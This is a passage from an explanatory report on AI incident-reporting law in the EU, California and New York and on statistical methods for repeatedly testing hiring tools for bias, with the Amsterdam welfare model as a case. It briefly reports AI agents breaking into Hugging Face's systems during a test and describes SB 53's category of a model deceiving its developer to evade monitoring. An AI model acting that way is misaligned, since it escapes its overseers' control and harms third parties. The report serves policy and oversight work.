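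The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) answers some of these questions. It lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that an indirect causal link is enough, so a provider could not avoid reporting just because a recruiter made the final decision. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft counts breaches of fundamental rights when they occur on a large scale, and gives discriminatory recruitment as an example. The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not include the words "large scale". Six lost selections a month at one employer might not qualify, while the same fault at fifty employers probably would, although an authority that wants early warning would prefer a report when the fault appears at the first employer.

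### What the EU postponed

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The regulation also weakened the upcoming rules on monitoring plans. By 2 February 2026, the Commission was due to adopt a binding template setting out what every plan must contain. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council reason that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. But providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to write their plans if they wait for the template, and authorities will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

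The new dates leave unclear when Articles 72 and 73 take practical effect. The postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date in *Article 73* and the later dates for the deployer's duties in *Article 26*.

Articles 72 and 73 have almost no practical effect yet. Both bind providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply yet. Article 72 also requires providers to check that their systems still comply with section 2, which does not apply yet either. The most natural reading is that monitoring and incident reporting start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. Neither the Act nor the amendment states this outright, so a cautious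 provider would already report a death that its system contributed to.

Many systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so it includes copies sold later. If a provider sold the first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 and has not changed the design since, none of these duties would apply to an employer who buys the tool in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

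Few hiring tools stay unchanged for two years, so most will probably come under the Act eventually. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but a series of small weekly updates might never count as one. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

The main argument for the delay is that the standards and enforcement authorities the Act relies on weren't ready. Providers were meant to show compliance by following harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications that the EU accepts as evidence that a product meets the law. The law firm Cooley points out that under the original timetable companies would have had to prove compliance without these standards. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* reports that the European standards bodies adopted special measures in October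 2025 to speed up the work and aimed to publish by late 2026. Many member states had also been late to set up the authorities that enforce the Act and receive reports of serious incidents.

The argument against the delay is that people already apply for jobs, loans and benefits through these systems. In their joint opinion of January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities raised concerns about postponing the core rules, given how fast AI was changing. If the fault in the example went unnoticed for the 16 months of the delay, group B would lose about 96 selections at this one employer. Discrimination and privacy law apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before using them, and the AI Act does not yet require the provider to look for it.

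The shortage of standards is a good reason to postpone design requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, because a provider may have to rebuild a product to meet them. It is a much weaker reason to postpone incident reporting. Providers can report a death within ten days, and employers can keep their logs for six months, without a technical standard. The EU could have started those duties on time wherever an authority existed, and it would have had more than a year of reports before the rest of the rules took effect.

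### Developers of the most capable models

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. These rules apply only to the company that develops the model, so an employer that uses it in a hiring tool has no duties under them.

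In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. The Commission's power to enforce it began a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

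Article 55 sets no deadlines in days. The *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, fills the gap:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- 10 days for a death
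- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer updates that report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses don't need their own reports, but a report on a serious incident should include any related pattern the developer has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template as following the code.

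California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

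SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

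SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the deception category requires no actual harm, so it is the only part of the law that covers something like a near miss. SB 53 does not require a report if someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, but a developer that has signed the EU code has five days to report the theft.

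New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Its definition of an incident now largely follows California's, but developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or having reasonable grounds to believe one has. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered more near misses, including weight theft, failures of safety controls and a model acting unprompted, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law kept the short deadline but dropped most of this broader coverage. For a regulator that wants to learn from failures before they hurt people, the coverage was probably worth more than the deadline, which doesn't apply to events that developers don't have to report.

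A breach in July 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and use it to argue for stronger requirements to share information. A break-in that injures no one falls outside three of California's four categories unless it is catastrophic in scale, and the fourth applies only if the model deceived its developer, but the EU code explicitly lists cyberattacks.

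OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. An event involving a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed in September, supports that concern. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but none for this kind of event.

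All of these rules also depend on the developer to recognise an incident and report it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they have changed since. It also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare. Without that capacity, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a developer that reports few incidents has had few or has not looked hard for them.

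### Medical devices and Colorado

Since 2021, the EU's medical-device rules have required manufacturers to monitor their products in use, including software that diagnoses disease. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report every year. The time limits for reporting incidents are 2, 10 and 15 days, much like those in the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the device rules count an incident as serious if it might have led to death or serious harm, so a near miss can be reportable. For AI in medical devices, the European Commission's text of Article 73 requires extra reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to the device rules.

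Colorado, by contrast, dropped its requirements for repeated checks before they took effect. Its 2024 AI law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to repeat an impact assessment every year, check each system annually for discrimination, and tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they found any. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review on request. Applicants will be able to question individual rejections, but the law won't require employers to look for a pattern across all of them, whereas New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools.

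| Law | Who has to comply | Recurring duty | Reporting deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks and monitor the system throughout its lifetime | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee and monitor the system, keep logs | Immediately for a serious incident | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
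| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the code binds only those that sign it | Track, document and correct serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Review the safety framework yearly, send regular risk summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
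| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Review the safety framework yearly | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU medical-device rules | Device manufacturers | Monitor devices in use, update safety reports | 2, 10 or 15 days | 26 May 2021 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | Give notices, explanations and human review in individual cases | None for incidents | 1 January 2027 |

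## How is a live system tested for bias again and again?

The AI Act obliges providers to monitor their systems, but it leaves them and their customers to work out how to measure bias. A bias test that an organisation can repeat has seven steps:

1. Choose the harm to look for and a measure that would reveal it.
2. Define the groups to compare.
3. Find out or estimate, by lawful means, which group each person belongs to.
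4. Set a baseline and a threshold for raising an alarm.
5. Decide how often to test.
6. Investigate each alarm.
7. Fix the cause and test again.

Repeated testing makes the threshold much harder to set, because one that works well for a single test can raise many false alarms when the employer applies it every month.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure of bias depends on the harm. A sepsis warning system does the most damage when it misses a patient. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, would therefore compare the share of cases missed in each group, citing an estimate that survival in septic shock falls by about 7.6% with each hour's delay in treatment. For a hiring tool, the most harmful error is rejecting someone who would have done the job well. Employers rarely find out when this has happened, so they also need a measure that doesn't require knowing how rejected applicants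 would have performed.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | (selected ÷ applicants) in one group, divided by the same fraction in the group with the highest rate | Decisions and groups |
| Difference in true positive rates | TP ÷ (TP + FN) in one group, minus the same in the other | Decisions, groups and true outcomes |
| Difference in false positive rates | FP ÷ (FP + TN) in one group, minus the same in the other | Decisions, groups and true outcomes |
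| Calibration error within a group | Sum over score bands of (*n*ₘ ÷ *n*) × the gap between *y*ₘ and *p*ₘ | Scores, groups and true outcomes |

TP is the number of suitable people the tool selected, and FN is the number it rejected. FP is the number of unsuitable people it selected, and TN is the number it rejected. For calibration, the analyst sorts a group's *n* applicants into bands by score. Band *m* holds *n*ₘ people, *y*ₘ is the share of them who turn out to be suitable, and *p*ₘ is the average chance of being suitable that the tool gave them. The selection-rate ratio is the only one of these measures that the employer can compute before it knows the outcomes.

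Equal selection rates can hide unequal errors. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group A are suitable, and 25 of the 100 in group B. At launch the tool selects 80 people from group A, of whom 70 are suitable, and 20 from group B, of whom 12 are suitable. The ratio of selection rates is 1.0, yet the tool selects 70% of the suitable people in group A and only 48% in group B. If it gave everyone it selected an 85% chance of being suitable, that estimate was close for group A, where 87.5% were suitable, but far too high for group B, where 60% were.

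When groups differ in the share of people who are truly suitable, a tool generally cannot satisfy all these measures at once. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had unequal false positive rates for Black and White defendants, and the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. The employer should therefore write down its measure before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find one that gives a favourable result.

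### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest source of demographic data is the applicants themselves. An employer can ask for their sex and ethnic origin on a voluntary form that recruiters do not see. Some people decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

An analyst can also estimate group membership, for example from surnames and addresses, but mistakes usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose the true selection rates are 20% for the 400 applicants in group A and 14% for the 100 in group B, and the estimate puts 20 people from each group in the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to selection, the measured ratio of group B's rate to group A's will be about 0.77 instead of 0.70. Mistakes related to selection could raise or lower the ratio.

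In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act gives the employer a legal basis for using such sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council included deployers because a deployer's actions can cause bias, as can a provider's design. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked that the scope be clearly limited and that the data be used only when strictly necessary. The final text requires deployers to record why they needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

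Two of the conditions make repeated testing harder. First, the European Parliament and Council require the employer to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The employer therefore can't keep every applicant's ethnic origin as a permanent baseline, though it could presumably keep anonymous monthly totals. Second, the ban on sharing the data makes it harder to use an outside auditor. The employer could run the auditor's code itself and hand over only the totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined its welfare model.

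### Setting the alarm

The employer can use the launch test as a baseline for later results. The recruiters' own record from before the employer adopted the tool is a second baseline, and is more useful for deciding whether to keep the tool.

The 0.8 line comes from US guidelines whose future is uncertain. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The US employment regulator, the EEOC, plans to rescind parts of them, and the law firm Ogletree reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will remain liable for disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that disadvantage one group more than others, even if the guidelines are withdrawn. Employers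 can still use 0.8 as an internal alarm, because its usefulness for monitoring depends on how well it separates real changes from chance.

It does badly by that standard on one month's data. Suppose the true selection rate is 20% for both groups, and group A's rate is treated as fixed. Chance alone then leaves group B with 15 or fewer selections in about 13% of months. (The earlier figure of one month in six is higher because group A's results could vary too.) The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.87¹², or about 81%.

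The table compares monthly counts with counts over longer periods on the same basis. The last two columns assume that group B's true rate falls to 14% at the start of a testing period.

| Months pooled | False alarm per test | At least one false alarm in a year | Test catches a fall to 14% | Average time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 81% | 68% | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 82% | 3.7 months |
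| 6 | 0.5% | 1% | 91% | 6.6 months |
| 12 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 97% | 12.3 months |

Group B loses about 9 selections on average before a monthly test detects the fall, and 22 when the test pools three months of data. Monthly testing protects applicants best if the employer can investigate one or two false alarms a year. If every alarm means suspending the tool, staff will soon stop trusting the alarms.

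A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, makes better use of the same monthly figures. The analyst keeps a running total of shortfalls, *C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + 20 − *x*ₜ − 3), where *x*ₜ is the number of group B applicants selected in month *t*. The 3 is an allowance for ordinary variation, so the total rises only in months when the shortfall is more than 3, and it keeps rising if such shortfalls persist. With the alarm set at 9, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 7%, and the chart detects a fall to 14% in a little under four months on average. That is about half the false alarms of three-month pooling, with almost the same delay.

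These figures hold only if the tool's normal selection rate is 20%. When Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM alarms on simulated patients, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random sample of patients they had drawn than on the disease. An alarm limit tuned on one sample did not transfer to another. Their data are entirely synthetic, but the finding is a good reason for the employer to set its limit from its own history rather than copy the provider's.

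Standard software may not do any of this. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that the open-source fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn evaluate a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recomputes bias measures on each new period of live data, but it evaluates each period separately, whereas a CUSUM carries small excesses forward into the next period.

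### A test that stays valid however often one looks

An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm when the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and checks the result once. An analyst who checks again each week, and stops when the result seems alarming, has many chances to raise a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined.

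Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built such a test around an imaginary gambler who suspects that the tool is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new pair of applicants, one from each group:

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ(*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ))

Here *K*ₜ is the gambler's money after pair *t*. The value of *a*ₜ is 1 if the tool selects the group A applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and *b*ₜ is the same for group B. The gambler must choose the stake *λ*ₜ, between −½ and ½, before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.3, the money grows by 30% when the tool selects only the group A applicant and shrinks by 30% when it selects only the group B applicant. It stays the same when both get the same decision.

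If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. For a 5% limit, the employer raises the alarm at 20 units and can check as often as it likes. The monthly threshold, by contrast, gives an 81% chance of a false alarm in a single year. If the tool does favour one group, the gambler learns which way to bet and the money tends to grow exponentially.

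The drawback is that the test can take months to detect a difference. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²*α*)), where Δ is the difference in selection rates. Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the wait. In the example Δ is 0.06, and a gambler who knew the best stake from the start would need about 470 pairs, or nearly five months of group B applicants. Comparing each group B applicant with the average of four group A applicants would shorten this to about three months. A real gambler would take longer because they have to learn the best stake.

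The employer can also build in a tolerance, *ε*, by subtracting it from each bet and playing two games at once, one for each direction, with half the money in each. The wait then depends on how far the difference exceeds the tolerance. At a 20% selection rate, the 0.8 line is a tolerance of 4 percentage points, so a fall to 14% exceeds it by only 2, and the wait is at least nine times as long. That is too long to be useful for an employer with 100 group B applicants a month, but not for a provider that can pool its customers' results. A small employer would do better to test for any difference and then judge whether it is large enough to matter.

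In experiments with credit, census and health-insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch. Without correction, the repeated test raised far more false alarms than its nominal rate, in a few cases over 50%. Tightening the threshold with every batch lowered the rate but delayed detection, and betting usually detected bias sooner at the same rate of false alarms. Betting also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, while the corrected test sometimes did not. Neither approach is sure to catch a bias that appears for a few weeks and then goes away.

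*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that, after each decision, estimate how biased a system has been so far. Some of their error margins hold for all times at once, while others hold only for any single time. An analyst who checks daily and acts on the worst figure needs the first kind.

### Investigating an alarm and testing the fix

An alarm shows that selection rates differ but not why. The analyst can compare the ratio by job, recruitment channel and version of the tool, and check for missing data. Software designed to identify the cause also needs checking. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether a disparity came from proxies (features that stand in for group membership) or from inconsistent labels in the data. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases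 in which proxies were the cause, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed.

A fix can improve one measure without reliably improving another. In the same simulations, choosing a separate cut-off score for each group reduced the difference in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the scores for each group made the predicted risks more accurate but reduced the difference in error rates in only 19 runs. US federal law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

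When the provider delivers a corrected version, the employer will want to know whether the disparity has really shrunk. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study the natural way to find out, which is to run the old and the new version on the same cases and compare the sizes of their gaps:

*D* = average over periods of (|gap of the new version| − |gap of the old version|)

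A negative *D* means the update reduced the disparity. But a small sample makes a small gap look bigger than it is, because chance differences in either direction count as positive. In the running example, the measured monthly gap would average about 3.6 percentage points even if both true rates were 20%.

This can make an update look better than it is. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the old version has no gap and the new version has a 5-point gap. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, sampling error inflates the old gap by 1.99 points and the new one by only 0.04. The measured increase therefore averages about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate more stable, but it remains about 2 points too low.

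The choice of statistical method also affects the verdict. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching to another common way of calculating the margin of error raised correct verdicts from 78 to 376, but also raised wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were that a disparity had shrunk when it had not. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing in advance how large a change must be to count, and reporting each group's results separately. A gap can also close because the tool has become worse for the better-treated group.

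### Late and missing outcomes

Error rates and calibration can be measured only once true outcomes are known. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loans, where a bank learns only much later who defaults, and distinguishes monitoring that uses true outcomes from monitoring that does not. The employer can do both by tracking selection rates and the distribution of scores now, and comparing scores with job performance a year later. For that comparison, it must record which version of the tool made each decision, or it will blame the current version for an earlier version's mistakes.

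An employer doesn't find out whether it was right to reject an applicant unless it checks. It could send a random 10% of rejected applicants to a human interviewer and count each of them as ten people. Chugg and colleagues use the same kind of weighting for data in which some people were more likely to be sampled than others. The weights work only if everyone had some chance of being in the sample, and the random interviews give rejected applicants that chance.

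At 86 rejections a month, a 10% sample from group B comes to about 100 interviews a year. If 15 of those applicants proved suitable, the employer could estimate that the tool had wrongly rejected about 150 people in the group that year. The estimate would be rough, and interviews are an imperfect guide to job performance. But without the sample, the employer has no direct evidence about the people the tool may have harmed most.

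### Small and overlapping groups

Results for group B as a whole may hide what happens to smaller groups within it, such as older women. If there are 10 older women a month and the tool selects 20% of them on average, their ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in about 38% of months. Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each group, which makes real disparities in small groups even harder to find.

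When an audit finds no disparity for a small group, the result may mean very little. Roy and colleagues note that there may be no disparity, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and the printed result would look the same in each case. Error rates rest on fewer cases than the group's size suggests. The true positive rate uses only the suitable members of the group, so a group of 100 may provide 25 useful cases.

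To deal with this, the employer can report, next to each clean result, the smallest change the test could have caught. For the monthly count of group B, that is a fall from 20% to about 13%, if the employer wants to catch it four times in five. For older women in group B, the employer would do better to pool a year's data and read a sample of individual rejections than to publish a monthly ratio.

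### Matched inputs for language models

If the tool uses a language model, the employer can also test it without real applicants. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, an analyst prepares pairs of résumés that differ only in the name or another marker of group membership. The analyst then counts how often the tool advances only one résumé in a pair, and which one. The test requires no outcome data and no sensitive data about real people, and the analyst can repeat it on the day of an update.

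The test needs many pairs because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose chance alone makes a tool treat the two copies differently in 7% of pairs. With 200 pairs, the measured gap between the names would typically be off by about 1.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the 2.12-point gap Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo. With 1,000 pairs the typical error is 0.8 points, and with their 24,024 pairs it is under 0.2. The analyst should also use many names for each group, so that one unusual name can't skew the result, and vary the order in which the tool receives the copies.

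Matched pairs detect only the effect of the marker the analyst changes. A real applicant's group may also show in schools, clubs, career breaks or turns of phrase, which a matched test keeps the same. A tool could therefore treat both names identically and still select group B at 0.70 of group A's rate, which suggests that the cause lies elsewhere in the applications. Names may signal social class or age as well as ethnic origin.

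A fixed set of test pairs becomes less representative as jobs and applicants change, and a provider that knows the set can tune its product to pass. The employer could keep part of the set constant for monthly comparisons and replace the rest regularly. It should run the pairs through the complete product, because testing only the underlying model would miss the effects of the provider's instructions and filters.

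### Studies of fairness over time

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked the fairness of three models over ten years of data from US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The dataset covered 1,739,666 operations. They left one copy of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from actual outcomes across all patients.

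In the unchanged models, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell for both Black and White patients, and fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration returned the gap between women and men to about its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and had no effect on it for pneumonia. It made pneumonia predictions more accurate for both Black and White patients, but the gap between them remained.

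The measures also gave conflicting results. The unchanged pneumonia model's calibration became more equal between the sexes, but only because it got worse for men. Recalibration helped men more and so preserved the original gap. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so an update aimed at the whole population mostly reflects their results.

Davis and colleagues built these models for the study, and no surgeon used them, so the results show how fairness can drift in real patient data but not how that drift would affect patients' care. Even with 1.7 million operations, they had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and White.

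A laboratory experiment suggests that retraining can have a similar effect. In *Time to Fake It* (2026), researchers trained detectors of AI-generated images on the output of eleven image generators, one after another. The detectors became less fair on images from earlier generators, and the loss of fairness was not proportional to the loss of accuracy. On two test sets, accuracy fell relatively little but fairness fell substantially. A team that checks only overall accuracy after each update could miss such a decline in fairness.

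### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam corrected a model for bias before using it on real people, and then measured the bias again. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

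The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so one risk was that it could learn the caseworkers' biases. Another was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

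Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. For the original model, the verdict depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.86% | 43.88% |
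| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

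The city then reweighted the training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. After retraining, the two groups had almost equal shares of wrongly flagged people. But the difference in the last measure in the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not checked.

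The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates called for it to stop. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the national algorithm register, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it will be closely monitored during the pilot.

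The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding those that deserved flagging.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If, for illustration, half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of applicants overall, a 22% difference between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center reports that they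 did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, which left the city nothing to compare the model with.

The project manager said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating, and the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, instead ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

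Repeated measurement worked here in that the city found the problem within months and someone with authority acted on it. A single test after the correction would have cleared the model. However, in September 2025 the register entry listed the model as out of use but still contained the claim that the model treated groups more equally.

Stopping the model did not end the bias in Amsterdam's welfare checks, because the city went back to its caseworkers. Its own test had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but, by June 2025, had postponed it several times.

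## How is an AI incident found, contained and learned from?

When a bias test raises an alarm, someone has to deal with a possible incident. Organisations that run software usually have a process for this. Staff detect a fault, check that it is real, rate its severity, contain it, save the evidence and tell the people who need to know. Then they look for the cause, remove it and close the incident. They also hold drills between incidents.

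AI makes almost every step harder. When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually repeat the input, reproduce the failure and correct the faulty code. Microsoft explains in its security guidance that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and that a bad answer cannot be traced to one line of code. The employer's screening tool gave no error message when its selection-rate ratio fell to 0.70. It returned a decision on every application, each rejection looked plausible by itself, and the cause lay with the provider.

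### Detection

Automatic monitors miss many AI faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models, with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

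| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to bring an incident under control | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Microsoft did not release the actual times, so the units show only how the averages compare. On these averages, generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long. The paper's text gives 1.83, which doesn't match its figures.

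This is partly because the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. These adapted monitors can detect failed requests, but they count a fluent wrong answer as a success. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so monitoring may well have improved since.

Microsoft's customers could report bad output because they could see it. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks the same whether or not the tool is biased. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harm spread across many people, and then depend on reports from those affected. Applicants can't tell whether biased screening has affected them, so the employer needs the monthly count, however good its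 complaints procedure is.

Complaints are still worth collecting because they can reveal faults that barely change the ratio, such as a misread diploma. The employer could give recruiters a simple way to flag an odd decision and put a contact address in every rejection letter.

### Triage

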